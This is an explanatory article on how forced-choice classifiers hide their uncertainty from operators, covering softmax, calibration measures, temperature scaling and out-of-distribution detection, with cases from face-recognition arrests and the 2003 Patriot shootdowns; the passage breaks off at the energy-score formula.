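# Showing operators how unsure a classifier is when it always gives an answer

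## A classifier that cannot say "I don't know"

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a set of blood tests, to one of several categories, called labels. Developers fix the list of labels first, then train the program on examples that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match those people's labels. Hospitals use classifiers to read scans, police forces to search for faces, and armed forces to identify vehicles in video.

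Many of these programs are forced-choice classifiers, which must give every input one label from a fixed list that has no entry for "none of these" or "too close to call". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to answer, and starts from the observation that ordinary models always return a prediction, even when it is likely to be wrong. The operator, meaning the person who sees the output and decides or acts on it, may be a radiologist, a detective or a soldier at a video feed. If the display gives only the label, the operator cannot tell a near-certain identification from a weak guess.

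### From an image to one label

The program first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* uses a small example, an image of two by two pixels with three possible classes. For each class, the program multiplies the four pixel values by four weights, adds the products, and adds a constant. Twelve weights and three constants therefore produce three logits. A modern network has many layers of computation before this step, so the weights apply to features of the image instead of raw pixels. The last step is the same, and Dietterich writes it as one weighted sum per label in the lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*.

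Raw scores can be negative and have no upper limit, which makes them awkward to read. A function called softmax converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the total:

p(j) = exp(o_j) / [exp(o_1) + exp(o_2) + … + exp(o_K)]

Here o_j is the raw score of label j, K is the number of labels, and p(j) is the confidence score of label j. Take an invented classifier with four labels for vehicles, and an invented image that produces these raw scores:

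| Label | Raw score | exp(raw score) | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel carrier | 1.2 | 3.32 | 39% |
| Truck | 1.0 | 2.72 | 32% |
| Tank | 0.3 | 1.35 | 16% |
| Car | 0.1 | 1.11 | 13% |

The program then picks the label with the largest score, and the screen shows "personnel carrier". The largest score can still be small. It can be just over 25% with four labels, or just over 1% with a hundred. In the example, "personnel carrier" scored only 39%, seven points ahead of the truck, but the operator sees the same two words as if it had scored 99%.

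Showing the percentages would restore some of what the label hides, but softmax has already thrown something away. Subtract 10 from each of the four raw scores, so that they run from −8.8 down to −9.9, and the percentages come out exactly as before, because the common factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. Only the differences between raw scores survive. If a uniformly low set of raw scores was a sign that the image resembled none of the four vehicles, that sign is gone by the time the percentages exist. (Raw scores are not a dependable measure of resemblance either, but whatever their common level had to offer is lost.)

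Requiring the scores to add up to 1 builds in what *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes as a closed-world assumption, that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) therefore proposes reading a softmax score as the probability of a label given that the input belongs to one of the known classes. The 39% then means "if this is a personnel carrier, a truck, a tank or a car, there is a 39% chance that it is a personnel carrier". Suppose an operator knows that only half of the objects on a certain road are any of those four things. The chance of a personnel carrier is then closer to 0.5 × 0.39, or about 20%. The classifier doesn't estimate the 0.5, and the 0.39 can be read as a probability only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.39 are right about 39% of the time.

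### Three reasons for doubt

A low score, or a high score that should have been low, can have different causes, which call for different responses from the operator.

The image may be ambiguous between known labels. Seen from directly above, a covered truck and a personnel carrier can look much alike, however sharp the picture. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more training data does not always fix this, because examples of two classes will still overlap if the features available to the model do not separate them. Evidence of another kind, such as a side view, helps. A model can also split its score evenly because both labels are correct. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog, which a two-label model scores at 0.5 each. An operator would naturally take that for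 indecision, but the model may have found strong features of both animals, and would have scored each at 0.9 if softmax did not force the scores to sum to 1.

A classifier may also be unsure because the image is poor. Dust, darkness, motion blur or a failing sensor may have removed the details it needed, and the remedy is often to look again, from closer or with another camera. The research literature does not usually treat poor images as a separate cause. Hendrickx and colleagues divide the reasons for declining to answer into ambiguity and novelty, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) does the same. Poor images fall under both, because missing features produce ambiguity and a broken sensor can produce data unlike anything in the training set. It makes sense for a display to show poor images as a separate cause, since this is the doubt that an operator can most often remove on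 the spot.

The object may also belong to none of the labels. The 2024 review gives the example of a cactus shown to the cat-and-dog model, which must label it a cat or a dog. The picture is an extreme case of an unfamiliar input, one unlike the training data. A sharper picture or a careful comparison of the two labels will not help, because neither label is correct.

A classifier often gives one label a high confidence score even when the input is unlike anything it was trained on. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, returned a digit with a confidence score of 91%. The paper attributes such results to the exponential in the softmax formula, which magnifies small differences between raw scores. If one label's raw score is one point higher than another's, its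 confidence score is 2.7 times as large, and a lead of three points makes it 20 times as large.

*GIM* (2020), which proposes another kind of classifier, later reported the same behaviour. A network trained on three classes of points was given points from a fourth, and it put them in class 3 with high confidence. The paper attributes this to training, which teaches a network to tell the classes apart but not what each class is like. A point far from every training example still falls on one side or the other of the borders between classes, and it may be far from any border, where the scores are highest.

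The scores are still of some use. The same 2016 paper found that correctly classified examples tend to have higher top scores than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, so a low score is a fair reason to hesitate. A high score is a much weaker reason for confidence, which is why there are methods built specifically to detect unfamiliar inputs. The scores also don't show why the classifier is unsure. Scores of 39%, 32%, 16% and 13% could come from a clear view of a vehicle that resembles two others, a blurred view of an ordinary truck, or a combine harvester. Dietterich lists ambiguous features, noisy labels, sparse training data and a category absent from training as threats to a classifier's competence, and notes that traditional classifiers make predictions in all of these cases.

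### What the operator believes about the system

A wrong label does harm when someone acts on it, and what that person does depends partly on what they think the label means. A US Defense Department guide illustrates this with an invented case. The guide, dated April 2024, covers human systems integration (HSI), the work of designing, testing and sustaining a system so that its users can do their jobs with it effectively and safely. It is one of a set of frameworks for testing AI that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced in May 2024. On page 20, the guide describes a classifier that labels objects in video and always returns its "best guess". The operator mistakenly believes that the classifier can answer "I don't know", and the case ends with an attack on a school bus.

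An operator who thinks the classifier can decline to answer will take any label as evidence that it was sure enough to give one. Suppose the classifier labels 100 objects and gets 20 wrong, but the operator assumes it would have declined to answer on 18 of those 20. The operator would then expect only 82 labels, 80 of them correct, and could reasonably treat any label as about 98% reliable, when the true figure is 80%. The operator therefore sees no reason to check the labels, even for the objects that most need checking.

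Halving the error rate would make such events rarer, but the operator would still misunderstand the classifier and be just as falsely assured by each remaining error. An operator who knew that the classifier must label everything, including buses, could look at the video again or ask for another source, even if the classifier stayed the same. Alternatively, the developers could make the operator's belief true by building a classifier that withholds its label when it is uncertain.

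An operator's mental model is what they believe about how the system works, which they use to predict what it will do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) focuses on one part of this model, the operator's beliefs about which inputs the system gets right. If those beliefs are wrong, the operator may accept incorrect advice or reject correct advice.

Overtrust is believing a system more dependable than it is in the situation at hand. Over-reliance is the behaviour that can follow, accepting outputs that are wrong. The distinction goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors* that treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions as circumstances allow. In the school-bus case, the belief that the classifier would have declined to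 answer if unsure leads to too much trust in its label, and then to the attack. Overtrust can also be local. An operator may have a sound opinion of how well the classifier does on trucks and tanks and still overtrust it when a bus comes into view.

Overtrust and over-reliance can each occur without the other. An operator may overtrust the classifier for months and do no harm, because the labels happen to be right or because a rule requires confirmation from a second source. An operator may also over-rely on a classifier without overtrusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the pressures, apart from trust, that affect reliance. That paper is about language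 models, but a soldier with ten seconds and one camera is under the same pressures. Correcting a false belief about the classifier will do little for that soldier, who needs more time or a second camera.

Bansal and colleagues tested how readily people correct a mental model on their own. In their game, online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could score well only by learning when Marvin failed. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and declining the advice earned nothing. At those stakes, accepting advice makes money on average only where Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. A worker who accepted advice that was right 39% of the time would lose about 8 cents per object on average.

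The workers' losses shrank as they learned over the rounds. They scored better when Marvin's failures followed one simple pattern than when they followed two, but learning was slow even for an easy pattern. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then went wrong on small blue ones, and then on a red one again. She made most of her mistakes before about round 45. Ibrahim and colleagues later listed the user's estimate of whether the model is correct as one of three influences on reliance, along with the user's confidence in their own answer and the stakes.

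In the game, workers learned immediately whether each choice had been right, which doesn't happen in most workplaces. They also saw Marvin fail early and often. An operator who starts out believing that a classifier can say "I don't know" may get neither immediate feedback nor early, frequent failures to learn from. On easy inputs, a classifier that declines when in doubt behaves exactly like one that never declines, so weeks of correct labels on ordinary vehicles give the operator no way to tell which kind is in use.

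## How operators come to trust a poor guess

In the earlier vehicle example, an operator who sees only "personnel carrier" doesn't learn that "truck" came a close second, and so has no special reason to look for a cargo bed or a canvas cover. Someone deciding between the two will check different parts of the picture from someone asking only whether it shows a personnel carrier.

The operator may also assume that the classifier was sure because it gave a label. This assumption is usually sound with people, because a colleague in doubt tends to hesitate or say so, but a forced-choice classifier gives a label however unsure it is.

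Most vehicles that pass are ordinary, and the classifier labels them correctly. Checking these labels never changes anything, so the operator checks less. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who have no information about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure of. For the operator, those cases are clear views of common vehicles, which any competent classifier labels well. The operator may then trust the classifier on dim or unusual images too, where it is least reliable.

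Then an object appears that fits none of the labels, and the display looks the same as always. In an interactive article by PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, a classifier labels anything the reader draws as a digit. On a screen without scores, a scribble and a neat seven would each appear as a single digit. If the operator has stopped checking labels carefully by the time such an object appears, the wrong label goes into a report or onto a target list, much as in the school-bus case.

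### Automation bias, and what forced choice adds

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) mentions a related belief, the "perfect automation schema", which leads some people to expect automation to be almost always right. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (missing a problem because the machine did not point it out). It also discusses complacency, the failure to notice a machine's mistakes, which appears mostly when people have other work to do. Experts and novices alike show both problems, and the review concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

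In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Participants who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all of them. Constant reliability and competing tasks therefore accounted for many of the missed failures, and an operator watching a video feed usually works under both conditions.

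Experience only partly protects people from accepting a wrong suggestion. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

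People stopped checking the engine monitor even though it had no fixed list of labels. Reduced checking is therefore a general hazard of steady automation, and it would also affect a classifier that can return "I don't know". Hiding the runner-up is a display choice, so it can happen with any classifier.

Forcing a classifier to answer can also lead operators to mistake any answer for a sign that it was sure, and it guarantees that an object outside the list will get one of the listed names. A classifier that can withhold an answer may also misname such an object, but only when it fails to recognise the object as unfamiliar. Telling operators to "stay alert" solves neither problem, since an alert operator can still misunderstand what a label means.

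### Advice on unfamiliar inputs

Experiments disagree on whether people notice when a model's inputs differ from its training data. In *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2021) ran a randomised experiment that included such inputs. Participants relied on the model more for these inputs than for familiar ones. Telling people that a model may perform differently on different data reduced this over-reliance, but showing them how the data were distributed did not seem to help.

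*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports a more mixed result from three tasks, each with 1,296 online workers. In the first two, workers read a defendant's short profile and predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release (one task) or reoffend within two years (the other). In the third, they chose which of five professions matched an online biography. The researchers trained the models only on defendants older than about 25 and biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were unfamiliar inputs. Each worker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, and only some workers saw the model's predictions while judging. On unfamiliar inputs, the models' accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for defendants and 7 for biographies.

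In the pretrial task, workers agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for unfamiliar defendants than for familiar ones. The same drop occurred among workers who never saw a prediction, so much of it may have come from differences between workers' judgments of young defendants and the model's predictions, rather than from workers spotting bad advice. In the reoffending task, the drop appeared in only some conditions.

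For biographies, workers agreed with wrong predictions about as often on short texts as on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short text leaves readers unsure, so they may turn to the model. The biography task is the closer parallel to a blurred vehicle, where the poor input weakens both the operator's judgement and the classifier's. Ingram and colleagues cite a similar finding from a letter-detection task, in which people accepted a machine's advice more readily on harder trials. In all three of the 2021 tasks, workers who saw live predictions tended to agree with wrong ones more than workers who did not.

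In those tasks, the correct answer was always on the list. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested inputs whose correct answer was not on the list. Their 130 participants monitored a classifier that sorted images into cats and dogs. Each round showed 15 images for 18 seconds, and five of the labels were wrong. Half of the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, and the rest saw errors on other small mammals, such as squirrels. A yellow border marked every error as a low-confidence decision, and participants could change a label to "other". Those who saw the other mammals reported a better understanding of how the model worked and decided faster, but corrected fewer errors.

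The researchers had expected the reverse, since a squirrel labelled "cat" should be easy to spot. Time pressure may explain part of the result. Unlike an operator who sees only a label, the participants knew in advance that the classifier could not handle other animals and had a border drawing their attention to each mistake.

More recent work suggests that people over-rely on a model where it is weakest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence, 46 of which it got right. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided level on those 46 items but brought no meaningful gain on the other 76. When participants saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Because the model had low confidence on these items, they are a fair stand-in for inputs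 that a forced-choice classifier should have declined, although most of them probably had little in common with a video feed.

### Trust lost after confident errors

People can also do the opposite and stop using good answers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw a question, a simulated system's answer and its confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and learned the result immediately. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers and the score was their only useful clue.

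One group saw 60 answers whose confidence scores were a fair guide to correctness. Another saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more like the first ten. The first group bet 7 cents on average and made correct judgements 89% of the time, while the second bet 5 cents and was correct 78% of the time. After the five confident errors, participants also earned less per question, about 4.0 cents compared with 5.2.

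A further experiment varied the number of confident errors and followed the recovery. After five errors, bets averaged 5.4 cents up to the fortieth question and 5.3 cents from then on, compared with 6.6 and 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. The accuracy of participants' judgements recovered from 86% to 90%, close to the 92% of the group that saw no errors. After nine errors, it rose from 72% to 84%. Participants mostly relearned how to read the score, but their bets did not return to the earlier level. They were betting on their own judgement, so the smaller bets may reflect doubt about themselves as well as about the system. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. When the errors were all in one subject, such as mathematics, bets on trivia questions also fell, but by less.

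The game lasted under seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. The reaction matters for label-only displays because an operator who reads every label as confident will see every mistake they discover as a confident error. A few such errors on buses could make the operator doubt correct labels on trucks.

Distrust can cause errors too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants who overrode AI advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. That ratio depends on how well people do the task compared with the model, and it would reverse for inputs on which the model is usually wrong. Researchers also disagree about how much the seriousness of an error affects trust. Freel et al. (2025) cite some studies in which any noticeable error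 lowers trust about equally, and others in which the effect depends on how easily people detect the error and how they interpret it.

Operators rarely get the instant feedback that players get in the betting game, so they may over-rely on the classifier for months and then distrust it after one embarrassing case. Neither over-reliance nor distrust helps them decide which labels to check.

### Face searches that always return someone

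A face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and gives each stored photograph a similarity score. If the system applies a threshold, it returns only the photographs that score above it, which may be none. Without a threshold, it returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, ranked, for a person to review. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, who test such software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish these two uses in their 2019 report on face identification.

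If the person in the probe is not in the database, a search without a threshold still returns a full list of candidates, all of them wrong. This is a forced choice that produces several names instead of one label. The reviewer can see the runners-up, which a single label would hide, but still has to recognize without the system's help that nobody on the list is a match.

Reviewers are poor at checking the matches a face recognition system suggests. For their 2015 paper *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues gave participants lists that a real system had produced for screening passport applications. Participants had to decide whether the person in the probe image was on the list and, if so, which face it was. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system daily did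 no better than students, while specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, which shows that daily practice does not replace specialist training or selection. The error rates include missed matches as well as wrong picks, so they do not measure how likely a reviewer is to wrongly identify someone.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin later tested the effect of a prior answer in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They asked several hundred volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, some labelled with an earlier decision that the two were or were not the same person. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, whether volunteers believed they came from a computer or a human. Volunteers could still tell matching from non-matching pairs equally well, but the labels changed how readily they called a pair a match. Part of what people call automation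 bias may therefore be deference to any answer that arrives first.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a search of a photograph database listed him as a possible match for a shop thief. A Michigan State Police analyst had run the search on about 49 million photographs, using a surveillance picture of the thief. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams in court, his expired driving licence came ninth on the list of candidates. The analyst passed his name on as a lead, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of six photographs.

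That line-up was a weak check because the search had already selected someone who resembled the thief. A witness who then picks the same man is largely repeating the software's match. Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a face search and a photo line-up. A June 2024 settlement with Williams bars the department from arresting anyone based solely on a face-search result, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

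In January 2025 *The Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition searches, and found that police had often skipped basic steps such as checking alibis. More cases have come to light since. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In March 2026 the North Dakota outlet InForum reported that Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, had spent more than five months in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo. A detective had compared her photographs with the suspect's and judged that her features, build and hair matched.

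These cases show that a false candidate can pass through human review and lead to an arrest. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the number of searches the police ran is unknown and an innocent person without a good alibi may never be counted. The cases also do not isolate the effect of the display, since the line-ups and unchecked alibis might have led to the same arrests with a better one. A threshold would have spared Robert Williams only if his photograph had scored below it, and in a database of 49 million faces some strangers will score very high.

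### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In both cases the Patriot's software misclassified the aircraft as a missile. The software classified objects using programmed rules about how they flew, not a model trained on examples.

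In May 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its rules for that class drew on many types of missile from around the world and were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

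Several other things had to go wrong before the misclassification killed anyone. The crew's electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and they had very little time. Their training had covered generic threats but included little on recognising false alarms, and it had taught them to engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

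A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended. Even if the software mistook only a small share of friendly aircraft for missiles, it could report more false missiles than real ones. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* in 2017 that crew training had relied on rote drills and given too little practice in judgement.

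The task force recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. Neither inquiry tested comparable crews with a different display, so neither could establish whether one would have prevented the crews from firing. A confidence score might even have made the crew more likely to fire on the Tornado, because the aircraft fitted the rules for a missile and a score measuring that fit would have been high. A useful warning would have needed to show the crew how many friendly aircraft fitted the same rules.

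## Measuring how far a guess can be trusted

A percentage beside the label helps an operator only if labels with that percentage are right about that often. Developers can come close to this accuracy for objects in the classifier's categories, in conditions like those of their test data. The percentages can become inaccurate with a new camera or in a new place, and an object outside the categories can still get a high percentage.

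### Calibration in numbers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every score p between 0 and 1,

P(the label is right, given that its score is p) = p

No test contains enough images to check every possible score, so developers group the scores into bands. They run the classifier on images that it did not see in training and whose true labels they know, then compare the average score in each band with the share of labels that were right. Invented results for 1,000 vehicle images might look like this:

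| Score band | Images | Average score | Labels right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.50 | 100 | 42% | 40 | 40% | 2 points |
| 0.50–0.70 | 150 | 61% | 81 | 54% | 7 points |
| 0.70–0.90 | 250 | 81% | 175 | 70% | 11 points |
| 0.90–1.00 | 500 | 97% | 435 | 87% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct labels against the score. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. All four points here lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident. With an average score of 97%, the top band should have 15 wrong labels among its 500, but it has 65. An operator who stopped checking labels above 90% would let through more than four times as many errors as expected from the scores.

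Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of images in each band:

ECE = Σ (images in band ÷ all images) × |share right − average score|

For the table, this gives 0.10 × 2 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.25 × 11 + 0.50 × 10, or 9 points. Where a mistake could do serious harm, Guo and colleagues suggest also checking the largest gap in any band, which is 11 points here.

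ECE has weaknesses that matter to someone approving a display. It changes with the number and width of the bands, and in a wide band, overconfidence in one half can cancel out underconfidence in the other. A low ECE also doesn't make a score informative. The invented classifier got 731 of its 1,000 labels right, so if it had given every label a score of 73%, its ECE would have been almost zero, but the scores wouldn't have shown the operator which labels to check.

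Two other measures are AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. It can also measure how well scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, counting a right label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right label scored 0.97 adds almost nothing, while a wrong one with the same score adds 0.94 before averaging. Lower is better, but a poor Brier score can come from wrong labels as well as from bad scores.

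### Temperature scaling

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4 and 10 points. The researchers trace part of the overconfidence to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its scores. In one of their networks, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during this stage while the probabilities got worse.

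The usual correction divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns the raw scores into percentages:

q(j) = exp(o_j / T) / [exp(o_1 / T) + … + exp(o_K / T)]

A temperature above 1 pulls the percentages closer together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls this arguably the most common calibration method and notes that the fitted temperature is typically above 1, because networks are commonly overconfident. The procedure is short:

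1. Train the classifier and then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on a set of labelled images kept out of training, and store the raw scores.
3. Search for the value of T that gives the true labels the highest probability overall. (Formally, T minimises the average of −log q for the true label.)
4. Use that T for every later image, and measure calibration on a further set of images that played no part in choosing it.

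The search takes a fraction of a second. The correction cut ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points for one network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, and from 5.5 to 1.9 points for a network with 1,000 classes. A more flexible correction, with a parameter for every pair of labels, raised the 100-class network's ECE to 25.5 points because it overfitted a small calibration set.

Take an invented image with raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0:

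| Label | Raw score | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel carrier | 6 | 97% | 79% |
| Truck | 2 | 2% | 11% |
| Tank | 1 | 1% | 6% |
| Car | 0 | under 1% | 4% |

Dividing all four raw scores by the same positive number cannot change their order, so the screen still shows "personnel carrier". If labels like this one are right 79% of the time, the operator now has a much better figure. But a combine harvester that produced the same four raw scores would also get 79%, because the correction uses only those scores and softmax compares the listed labels only with one another. A temperature of 10 would lower the harvester's figure to 35%, but it would do the same for every real personnel carrier with those raw scores.

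### When the camera or the place changes

Guo and colleagues assumed that later images would resemble the ones used to choose the temperature. A temperature chosen on clear daylight video may be far too low at night, when the classifier makes more mistakes. Researchers call this problem calibration under dataset shift, where the labels stay the same but the images no longer look like the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), and much of the work that followed relied on artificially corrupted pictures.

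Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues used real changes in the data instead in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For example, they trained breast-density models on images from one type of mammography scanner and tested them on images from others. They also tested chest X-ray models on another hospital's images and wildlife-camera models on images from new locations.

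For single models, a small change to temperature scaling gave the most consistent results. The researchers added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration images, about one for every ten, and set the target for each texture to an equal score for every label. With four labels and 5,000 calibration images, that would be 500 textures with a target of 25% per label. Confident scores on textures then push the temperature up, which lowers confidence on every image. That probably explains why the method helps in new conditions, where accuracy drops, and why it sometimes made calibration worse on familiar images. The method did at least as well as a more elaborate one designed for shifted data.

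Averaging the scores of three models also improved calibration on both familiar and changed images. Using the textures with averaging often made calibration worse, and the best results under shift came from fitting an ordinary temperature to each model before averaging. Models that started from large pretrained image networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. A developer can therefore do a good deal to improve calibration for a new scanner or location, as long as the object is still on the list; the study did not test objects outside the list.

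### Objects outside the list

Softmax scores rest on the closed-world assumption that every object belongs to one of the listed classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment of the scores can remove this assumption, because the network has learned only how the listed classes differ from one another.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives an earlier mathematical proof of how far the scores can go wrong. It covers networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the raw scores change in straight lines. An input moved far enough in almost any direction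 ends up in a region that goes on forever. There, one raw score grows steadily larger than the rest, and its confidence score approaches 100%. A temperature only makes this happen further out. The proof doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but the paper notes that the same technique can produce confident but meaningless predictions for images too.

The top confidence score still works as a rough detector of unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a classifier of ten kinds of object gave a familiar image a higher score than a photograph of an unrelated scene in 95% of pairs. The detector did worse when the unfamiliar inputs were closer to the training data. The figure was 85% for a digit classifier shown printed letters, which received an average confidence score of 92%. It was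 only 61% for a program that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text and was then given words from weblogs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described this baseline as still hard to beat, and Li and colleagues found it competitive in 2025.

Developers can also show the network unfamiliar examples during training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

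loss on familiar images + λ × loss on outliers

The outlier term grows as the scores for an outlier become less equal across labels, and λ sets the term's weight. Training this way requires retraining the network and a separate set of outliers. Hein and colleagues used noise images, while *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses artificial outliers generated from the network's own internal features, so nobody has to collect them.

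Outlier training can fail on objects unlike the outliers, and it can reduce the classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues applied it to a classifier for ten kinds of object. Detection improved on most of their test sets of unfamiliar images but not on handwritten digits, and accuracy on changed images of the ten known kinds fell by more than 10%. This is compatible with the benefit that Roschewitz and colleagues got from textures, because they used the textures only to choose a temperature. That leaves every label unchanged, whereas outlier training changes the network itself.

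A classifier with no label for "none of these" can be given an "other" label, but that label needs training examples of the things that will turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. If developers expect buses and farm machinery on a road, an "other" label trained on examples of both is well worth having, but it gives much less protection against objects they didn't anticipate.

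Distance scores compare the new image with the training images. Just before a network computes its raw scores, it represents the image as a long list of numbers called features. The most common distance score, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the average features μ_c of each class c and measures how far the new image's features f lie from the nearest average:

d = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

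The matrix Σ describes how features normally vary within a class, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where that variation is large. The method needs the training images and access to the network's internal numbers, which rules out many commercial systems. It fails when the network has never learned a feature that distinguishes the new object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score separated dogs from the known classes in 54% of pairs, barely better than chance, because the network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. Distances also reflect irrelevant differences. Keeping only the most useful directions improved detection by over 10 points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar objects.

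The energy score goes back to the raw scores and keeps the overall level that softmax discards:

E = −log[exp(o_1) + exp(o_2) + … + exp(o_K)]

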